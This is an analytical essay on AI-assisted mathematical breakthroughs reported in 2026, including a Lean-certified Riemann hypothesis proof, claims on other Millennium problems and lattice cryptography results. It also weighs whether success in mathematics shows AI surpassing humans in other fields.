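Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero, so the new proof uses a chain of "theta lifts", operations that each turn one highly symmetrical function into another. To estimate a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 lifts for X = 1,000,000. Alpöge expected this line to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

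He also admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Hindustan Times reports that he warned in a footnote that his summary of them "might make zero sense". If the account is accurate, Claude contributed ideas that Alpöge did not have, but he had picked the approach. Under Epoch AI's labels, that would be a "human + AI" solution. The account comes from an employee of the company that makes Claude, in the week the company went public, so the division of credit deserves more caution than the proof.

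### How outsiders certified the proof

Alpöge did not release a conventional paper. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it under four criteria:

1. The statement is correct. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
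2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers wrote a separate file with only Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, as did several other checkers that different people had written in different programming languages.

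The criteria come from a blog post of 12 November, eight days before the announcement, so nobody devised them to suit this proof.

A proof checker is itself a program, but it applies fixed rules of logic and does not guess as a language model does, and a bug in one checker is unlikely to occur in all the others. Two of the checkers also have a formal proof that they cannot accept a false argument, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. The volunteers ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

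Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran his own checks and found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no hidden assumptions, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). His checks also covered the generalised hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions, and wider versions remain open.

The Hindustan Times article about Alpöge's footnote was out of date when it claimed that nobody outside his team had confirmed that the code states the real problem. The third check had already confirmed this for the Riemann hypothesis on 21 November.

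### The joke and the shorter proofs

Alpöge's note also mentioned a written version of the argument more than 250,000 pages long. On 23 November he said this was a joke and apologised. According to Business Standard, he finds large numbers funny and had not expected people to take the figure literally. The figure still circulates, and The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* repeats it as fact.

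The original does run to 17 million lines, which Alpöge said were "full of garbage". On 25 November, Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff used Claude to produce two shorter versions that prove the same theorems. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable. The other has about 76,000, not counting comments and blank lines, and is over 200 times shorter than the original. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version a day later and found no errors (Techno-Science, 2026).

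Line counts are a poor guide to how hard a theorem is. The compact proof is about a sixteenth as long as the Lean version of the unit distance disproof, a far less famous result.

Rubinstein is also writing an explanation for mathematicians with help from Claude and two rival systems. The 22 November version has 265 pages and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. As of early December, no journal had published a complete account.

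The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems it chose in 2000. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it cannot pay before December 2028. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but said the institute had drawn up the rules before AI and had not decided whether Alpöge would qualify, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November because of its procedure, not because of doubt about the proof.

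### Yang–Mills and Navier–Stokes

Companies also claimed progress on two other Millennium problems. Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Solving the prize problem requires proving that the equations define a sound theory without approximations, and that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of the first of these.

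OpenAI asked five outside physicists to examine the claim, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. They checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, states the right problem. They have published the code but not the model's 1,147-page written proof, which they said they did not claim to understand fully. Mint reports that OpenAI gave no reason for withholding the proof.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. The prize problem is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite. In September OpenAI announced a flow that breaks down when a smooth outside force acts on it. The official rules allow a solution with such a force, but the result leaves open the better-known question of whether a flow can break down without one.

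Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, describes how OpenAI reached its proposed Navier–Stokes solution. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been using AI tools on the closely related Euler equations, which leave out friction. They had taken their basic approach from several years of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and it put its own agents on all the problems still open. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on an Euler problem and found something promising. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems until about 10,000 were working on Navier–Stokes at once. They reached the proposed solution 88 hours after the start, and a Lean version took another 17 hours.

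Buckmaster had put drafts into OpenAI's coding tool and asked whether the new model could have learned from them. OpenAI investigated and said his prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system. Even if so, the rumour itself gave OpenAI a useful hint that problems of this difficulty might be within reach. Mathematicians have less confidence in this proof than in the Riemann proof, according to a BBC report relayed by Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*.

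On 20 November, the day of the Riemann announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper in which they claim a breakdown without any outside force. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate (a file of computed values), which they had not released as of late November.

### Results about the limits of computing

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns formulas that are easy to write down but may be hard to evaluate. For a two-by-two grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 grid, each is a sum of about 2.4 billion billion terms. A shortcut evaluates the determinant in a few thousand steps, but nobody has found a similar one for the permanent.

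If VP ≠ VNP, no such shortcut exists, and the number of steps needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. One of OpenAI's August results was a much weaker statement of this kind, that any formula for the permanent of an n-by-n grid must have a size of at least about n⁴/log n.

On 24 November OpenAI released nine more papers. One of them concerns the matrix multiplication that AlphaEvolve had improved from 49 steps to 48. For large n-by-n matrices, the best methods known in 2024 needed about n^2.371 operations, and many researchers hoped to get close to n². OpenAI claims that the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25. Its paper argues that any method needs at least

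n^(9/4) / 2

multiplications or divisions. For four-by-four matrices this gives only 12, so the result does not tell anyone whether AlphaEvolve's 48 can be beaten. Another of the nine papers claims a faster version of the Fourier transform, a basic tool in signal processing, with a proof that nothing much faster is possible within a certain class of methods.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away. P versus NP, also a Millennium problem, is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports Aaronson's reaction and adds that several of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are grids of numbers in more than two dimensions. But VP ≠ VNP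 does not imply P ≠ NP. Varun Kanade of Oxford expects that the harder problem will probably need new approaches, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*.

The checks behind these claims vary a great deal.

| Claim | Checks so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Outsiders confirmed the statement and the proof with several checkers | A complete explanation that people can follow |
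| Yang–Mills, first half | Five physicists matched the Lean statement to the problem | The written proof, and the whole of the second half |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | OpenAI produced and checked a Lean version | The level of outside confidence that the Riemann proof has |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | The authors posted a paper and code | The numerical certificate and any outside check |
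| VP ≠ VNP | Three independent checkers accepted Anthropic's proof | Review by mathematicians, which Anthropic says has not happened |
| Matrix exponent of 2.25 | OpenAI published a Lean version for methods without division | A formal proof of the full claim, and independent review |

The last row shows why the statement matters. The paper allows division but the Lean version does not, according to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). A checker could therefore accept every line of the code even if the paper's claim were wrong.

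### Was the Riemann hypothesis named in advance?

A success counts for more if people singled out the problem beforehand. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, as saying that over the past three decades people had named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, above all other results in mathematics, as the obvious warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky's claim that a week before the proof arrived, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

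The record supports part of the first claim. In December 2024 Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, and told them to feel that way immediately, since the news would come eventually. Matt Schwartz won $200 from the mathematician Daniel Litt on an even-odds bet, made a day earlier, that there would be a proof by the end of 2026.

The evidence for three decades is weaker. Older writing about dangerous AI does mention the hypothesis, but for a different purpose. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a machine that turns the solar system into computers to settle it. He was warning about what a machine might do in pursuit of a harmless goal, and did not suggest that a proof would show that such a machine had arrived. Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* recalls that the mathematician Alain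 Connes said in 2000 that such problems were "totally inaccessible to computers", but he was referring to all seven Millennium problems.

It is safer to treat the Clay list as the thing that was named in advance. Grigori Perelman had solved one of the seven, which left six. Suppose a system that had decisively surpassed mathematicians would solve each with a probability of 50%, and a lesser one with a probability of 2%. The chance that the lesser system solves at least one is

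1 − 0.98^6 ≈ 11%

and for the stronger system it is about 98%. The likelihood ratio is 8.6, so a judge who started at 20% would end at 68%. That is less than the 86% for a single problem fixed beforehand, but far more than for one success picked from 652 Erdős problems. The list also shows what AI has not done. It has one certified solution, half of another and two unconfirmed claims about a third. For the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, OpenAI's October release claims only special cases, and P versus NP is open.

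### What forecasters expected

Yudkowsky's second claim matches a Metaculus chart, reproduced by Mowshowitz, that gave a central date of 2035 just before the announcement. In July the forecast had still been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz adds that many users rarely update their predictions, so active forecasters probably expected a proof somewhat before 2035, but well after 2026. A central date of 2035 also allows some chance of an early proof, so the forecast did not rule out 2026.

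Other predictions were similar. In mid-October, after the quasi-Riemann result, Tao said that proving the full hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and suggested 2050 as a date. Claude estimated a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window.

Surprise of this kind helps us estimate the chance of the result if AI had not surpassed mathematicians. Before November, well-informed people thought that chance was small. But they may have misjudged how hard the problem was, as well as how capable AI was. They would have been just as surprised if the hypothesis had been easier than people had thought for a century.

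The probability on betting markets that somebody will resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction. Edward Witten, the physicist who helped write the official Yang–Mills problem, still guesses that a proof of the mass gap is "pretty far off", though he concedes he might sound foolish.

### Objections that survive

Witten's view of the first half of Yang–Mills is a serious objection to counting that result as a decisive advance. The AI's proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Witten saw great complexity in Balaban's programme but no obvious obstacle, and believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s. This is one expert's guess, but he knows the problem as well as anyone. If he is right, the problem stayed open more because people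 left the work undone than because they tried and failed, and the working definition of a decisive advance requires that people made a real attempt.

His remark only partly applies to the Riemann hypothesis. Generations of leading mathematicians tried to prove it, but many experts spent little time on it directly because they saw no way to approach it, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Keating says that the quasi-Riemann proof uses many ideas that people had toyed with but never combined. From a first look, he thinks the full proof has completely different ingredients. His Oxford colleague James Maynard considers it too early to say how much of it is new. Nobody has suggested that ten more specialists would have found the proof decades ago. The only known competing attempt by a human is a 940-page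 manuscript by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who himself says it is far from ready.

The strongest objection to treating the Riemann result as evidence about AI alone is that a human steered the work. Alpöge picked the toy problem and the setting, and Claude had failed in August without him. The later success might be due to a better model, to his guidance or to the OpenAI result that opens his timeline. In the calculation above, if a specialist's guidance raised the lesser system's chance on each problem from 2% to 5%, the judge's final probability would be 48% instead of 68%. Someone could still test the effect of his guidance by repeating the work without him, using a model trained before 20 November.

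The objection that people steered the AI is much weaker against the October results, if nearly all of them did come from one agent and one prompt. Those problems are mostly less famous, and people had tried harder to solve some than others. The Riemann hypothesis has a long record of human failure, and the October release has repetition and independence from people, but no single result yet has all three. VP ≠ VNP comes closest, because it had been open for 47 years and two companies' systems proved it separately on the same day. If specialists confirm that the Lean code states Valiant's conjecture, and the companies' records show that nobody chose the approach, it could be better evidence about AI than the Riemann proof.

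Another complaint is that nobody can explain the proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify it, says that mathematicians know it is correct but "just don't know what the proof is". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng compares the feat to flying to the top of Everest in a helicopter, which is a great achievement in helicopter technology but has nothing to do with mountaineering.

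This complaint counts against the broad claim that AI has surpassed mathematicians at mathematics as a whole. Much of their work is building concepts that make a truth understandable and useful elsewhere. Almost nobody had doubted that the hypothesis was true, and mathematicians wanted to know why it was. The complaint does not weaken the narrower claim that a person and a machine proved something that people alone could not. Brute force cannot explain the result either, because nobody could find a 76,000-line argument by trying every possible text.

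That gap may close quickly. People built on the unit distance disproof within three months, and Alpöge expects most of his argument to turn out to be unnecessary. "Now the work on RH can begin," wrote Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago. He defends Alpöge with Litt's image of a library that contains every possible book. In Calegari's version, Alpöge found the book with the proof and took it off the shelf, but doesn't claim to have written it in the usual sense.

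## Judging whether success in mathematics carries over to other work

The Riemann proof is evidence of AI's ability in mathematics. Whether it also bears on medicine, engineering or AI research depends on why machines became so good at mathematics. If the reason is that a computer can check a proof, the success may not extend to fields without such checks. Or the same methods may work on anything that people can test, in which case mathematics came first because its tests are easy to run.

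### The case that mathematics is unusual

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, it hoped the benchmark would help track "research taste", a researcher's sense of which directions are worth pursuing. But it warned that mathematics might be unusually easy for AI, as chess and Go had been, because it is so formal. It also worried that the benchmark might leave out vaguer work, such as building a new theory, because problems whose solutions a program can check tend to be concrete.

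The worry about the sample has become less serious since then, because AI can now formalise far more of mathematics. *Transformation*, a weekly column in Quanta Magazine, describes the progress. In May 2026 Meta claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks, but the result was full of errors. In early September a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts were satisfied with the result. By November, Anthropic said the same job took 30 hours. A startup called Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that runs to tens of thousands of pages, and reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

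The same progress makes the comparison with chess more troubling. A system that can formalise almost any argument can check nearly all its own mathematics without waiting for people. If it makes one attempt at a time and learns from each, it can make about 525,000 attempts a year when a check takes a minute, but only 52 when the check is a one-week experiment. A five-year clinical trial would not produce even one result in that year. Running many experiments at once helps, but not when each idea depends on the outcome of the last.

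### Why the Erdős problems fell

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (August 2026) gives several reasons for AI's success on these problems. The main one is that most of the problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do better than in other branches of mathematics. The problems also vary widely in difficulty, so even a system with modest and uneven abilities could solve a few.

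Another reason is that Bloom had collected Erdős's problems on one website and worked out the most sensible version of each. Erdős published more than 1,000 papers, with problems scattered through them, and he sometimes worded the problems ambiguously. AI companies later realised they could use Bloom's list as a benchmark.

The website also attracted people who caught mistakes. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto posted what he and Liam Price believed was the first new solution by a language model alone to an Erdős problem. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in 1977. The pair's solution to a different problem in January survived the same scrutiny.

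Even with these advantages, the success rate was low at first. A team led by Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 problems that the website listed as open. In a January paper, they reported solving four, or 0.6%, and finding forgotten solutions to nine more.

These reasons don't fully explain the best result, the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. OpenAI's model used tools from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". Connecting distant fields is useful in every science, and a model trained on work from many fields may be good at it even when a computer can't check the answer.

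### The case that the methods carry over

Protein structure prediction had many of the same advantages as the Erdős problems, including precise targets of varying difficulty, but its answers came from experiments rather than proofs. AlphaFold 2's success shows that AI's advances extend beyond proofs, although AlphaFold 2 needed many measured structures to learn from.

The history of chess and Go also supports sceptics less than they might expect. Deep Blue's skill was useless outside chess because IBM had built the machine for that one game. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, trying many options, scoring them and learning from the ones that did well. Its skill at chess did not carry over to other work, but Google DeepMind later adapted its method to search for faster matrix multiplication and to prove Olympiad theorems.

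People who expect wide transfer conclude that the methods used in mathematics can work on any task with a score. In AI research, for example, the score could be how well a newly trained model performs. They can add that today's language models are already more general than any chess program, since a single model can write proofs and software and look for weaknesses in ciphers.

The weak point in this argument is what counts as a test. A useful test has to be quick enough to run thousands of times and hard to cheat, and a high score has to mean that the system did what people wanted. Lean does well on all three criteria if the theorem is stated correctly, and a speed test for a computer program does fairly well. But no program can reliably decide whether a research question was worth asking, or whether an experiment supports the conclusion drawn from it.

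### Evidence from AI research

AI research is a good place to test whether success in mathematics carries over, because it mixes work that a computer can score with work that needs judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the papers they produced. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result.

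Sceptics would predict this pattern, since the agents succeeded at the part that a computer can test and failed at the part that people had to judge. But two papers are a very small sample. A system that produced acceptable papers half the time would fail on both 25% of the time. NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of the papers that people submit, although its reviewers aren't judging answers to their own research questions.

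In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam looked at OpenAI's results on its own research tasks. He put the 80% time horizon at roughly 15 minutes and read the trend as flat.

In the simplest version of METR's curve, that corresponds to a 50% horizon of about an hour, compared with about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's own tasks. The gap suggests that real research is much harder for these systems than self-contained tasks. But the 15-minute figure is one commentator's reading of a company's data, and the two sets of tasks differ in many ways besides how easy they are to score.

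Both pieces of evidence also predate the most impressive mathematics of 2026, so they are a weak guide to what December's models can do. A more informative test would repeat Kirgis and colleagues' experiment with newer models and several dozen questions, and have the judges mark papers by people and AI systems without knowing which were which.

### Results that depend on a laboratory

In materials science, a computer can check part of the answer. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 were the most likely to be stable. Laboratories elsewhere had independently made 736 of the structures. This confirmation is useful, but it covers only 0.2% of the 380,000 and shows only that the crystals exist. More experiments would be needed to learn whether any of them would make a better battery or solar cell.

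The most publicised biological claim of autumn 2026 was that Claude had helped discover an enzyme system. That claim is hard to use as evidence while a university group says it had already shared its findings with the model. AI's achievements in physics that season were mostly mathematical, such as the first half of the Yang–Mills problem and a startup's announced proof, mentioned in Quanta's column, of a 2009 conjecture about quantum computers. These results may matter a great deal to physicists, but they provide little evidence about whether AI can predict what an experiment will find.

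### Encryption, where mathematics has practical effects

Encryption is the clearest case where a mathematical advance would matter outside mathematics. Most methods that protect messages and bank transfers, including RSA, rely on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A fast solution to one of these problems would break the methods that rely on it, without any laboratory work. Governments are now replacing older methods with "post-quantum" ones, which are meant to resist future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones.

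Claude's attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, was an early sign that AI could contribute to cryptography. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reported that human experts had reviewed HAWK for more than two years, and that the model found a better attack in 60 hours. The researcher who worked with it did not specialize in this kind of cryptography and mostly managed the project. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) called this result and the attack on weakened AES substantial advances, but said neither affected any system in use. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post from the following day, said the two results differed greatly in quality.

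On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Two American post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on lattice problems being hard. The main result is a method for quantum computers that solves some of these problems faster than any earlier method, but only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses. Anews' *Anthropic's AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026) quotes the company as saying that at the key sizes in use, the method is "dramatically slower than the methods that already exist".

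A new method can be faster than an old one and still be useless. Suppose the old method takes 2ⁿ steps for a key of size n, and the new one takes n¹⁰⁰. For n = 100, the old method needs about 10³⁰ steps and the new one needs 10²⁰⁰. The new method is faster once n is above about 996, but at that size both need around 10³⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could ever finish.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, examined the work. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the group found the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the group called the computation required "galactic", but it expects improvements soon and doesn't know whether they could ever threaten the real standards.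 It advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum encryption and asked for more standards based on different kinds of mathematics. Anthropic said that its long-term confidence in this family of lattices had fallen, although three of the four papers raised its confidence in a related family.

Nobody can use the attack, but the papers still change which methods experts recommend for data that has to stay secret for decades. This shows that AI's mathematical ability can matter elsewhere. But codebreaking of this kind is itself mathematics, so the result hardly helps in judging whether the ability extends to chemistry or medicine.

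Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Office of the National Cyber Director and the country's cybersecurity agency issued a joint warning, listed in NSA's *News & Highlights*, that is easy to confuse with the November papers. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies confirmed that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use, but didn't identify which. They said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate release, the NSA called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

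An unnamed US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning was about a different discovery from Anthropic's, but declined to name the companies. The article also appeared in Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

| Result | What outsiders can examine | What is missing or only reported |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK, July | Anthropic's description of the attack and some of its prompts | A version that affects a system in use |
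| Lattice papers, 30 November | Four papers, machine-checked proofs and an independent panel's assessment | The quantum computers needed to try the method |
| Weaknesses in current encryption, 2 December | Brief statements from US agencies | The discoveries themselves, the companies' names and the affected systems |

The unpublished discoveries may turn out to be the most important of the three, but for now they are weak evidence that AI has surpassed human codebreakers. Outsiders can't tell how hard people had tried to find the same weaknesses or how much of the work the AI did.

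### How often success has to happen

Some sceptics hold that isolated successes shouldn't count at all. On this view, AI would need to produce original research routinely, and with little help, in all but a few fields.

One argument for this criterion starts from a program that prints random text. If enough people read its output and published only the valid proofs, they would eventually publish important mathematics, but the readers would deserve the credit. A language model is a much better source of ideas than random text, but the argument still applies whenever people choose the target and pick out the good answers. It is weaker in mathematics, where Lean can identify valid proofs, than in fields where only a specialist can recognize a good idea.

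Tao's complaint about unreported failures applies here too. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he called the models' results "scattered successes". The article also describes a more systematic test, in which Tao and other mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system slightly improved on the best known answer to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the team, said an expert might have got any one of these results in a few months, but his team, who weren't experts in many of the fields, took a day or two for each.

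Neither AlphaEvolve's frequent but modest successes nor the single, enormous success of the Riemann proof would alone satisfy a strict sceptic. AI comes closest to routine success on the Erdős problems. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen of them over his career, has stopped trying because he sees no point once AI can do it.

The criterion faces two good objections. The first is that hardly any person meets it, since even great scientists do original work in only one or two fields. That matters little if the claim is that AI has surpassed humanity as a whole, but it makes the criterion far too strict for a claim about one field. The second is that new abilities usually appear first in rare and expensive demonstrations, often inside companies, so a judge who waits until success is routine will reach the correct conclusion late.

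It seems best to test success across most fields separately from repeated success within a field, which is already part of the working definition of a decisive advance. An evaluator could draw 20 fields at random, set a standard in each and count how many the system meets. A system that could meet the standard in only half of all fields would pass 15 or more about 2% of the time, while one that could meet it in 80% would do so about 80% of the time. The fields have to be drawn at random, because a developer who chose them could easily find 15 that resemble mathematics.

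### A yardstick that an experiment can settle

In a convincing test outside mathematics, the AI must make a prediction before anyone knows the answer, about a problem that specialists have tried and failed to solve. People with no stake in the result must then run an experiment to check the prediction. Manheim's objection that experts can't assess work that is better than their own doesn't apply, because the result is measured with an instrument.

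Superconductors would make a good example. A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. In 1993 researchers found a copper-based material that works up to about 133 kelvin (−140 °C) at ordinary pressure, and more than three decades of searching have raised that figure only modestly. Some hydrogen-rich compounds work at around 250 kelvin, but only at more than a million times atmospheric pressure. A reasonable target would be 200 kelvin, or −73 °C, at ordinary pressure. The test could go like this:

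1. The AI's developer deposits a sealed, dated list of 20 new compounds. Each entry has a recipe, a predicted temperature and the AI's probability that the compound will reach the target. A team of specialists without the AI deposits a list of 20, and so does a team that uses the best conventional software.
2. Four laboratories with no connection to the developer receive the 60 recipes in random order, without knowing who wrote them. Two laboratories try each recipe.
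3. A compound succeeds if both laboratories make it and find that, at 200 kelvin or above, it has no measurable resistance and expels a magnetic field.
4. The organisers publish every result, including the compounds that nobody managed to make.

The third step has strict rules because false alarms are common. In July 2023 a team in South Korea claimed that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature. Laboratories around the world tried to reproduce the result, and within about a month they traced the apparent drop in resistance to an impurity.

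Two attempts at each of 60 recipes, split among four laboratories, come to 30 attempts per laboratory, which would take about seven months at one a week. Allowing another six months for a fifth laboratory to repeat any success, the test would take a little over a year, or longer if the recipes are difficult. By comparison, volunteers certified the Riemann proof in a day. A similar test with a new drug could take ten years, by which time nobody would be using the AI that proposed it.

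One success from the AI's list and none from the others would be strong evidence. Suppose a system that had decisively surpassed materials scientists had a 20% chance of at least one success, since there may be no such material to find, and a lesser system had a 1% chance. The likelihood ratio would be 20, so a judge who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the AI had decisively surpassed materials scientists would raise that to 83% after a success. If every compound failed, the judge would lower it only to 17%. To meet the working definition, the AI would have to succeed repeatedly, for example with three compounds that aren't minor variants of one another, or with another success from a new list.

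The test would be useful even if nothing reached 200 kelvin. The organisers could compare the predicted temperatures with the measured ones, and give the probabilities a Brier score, as in a forecasting contest. If the AI predicted 150 kelvin for a new compound and the laboratories measured 148, and it came this close several times, it would have shown skill at predicting experiments. Specialists and conventional software would make predictions for the same recipes and be scored against the same measurements, so the results would also show whether either could match the AI.
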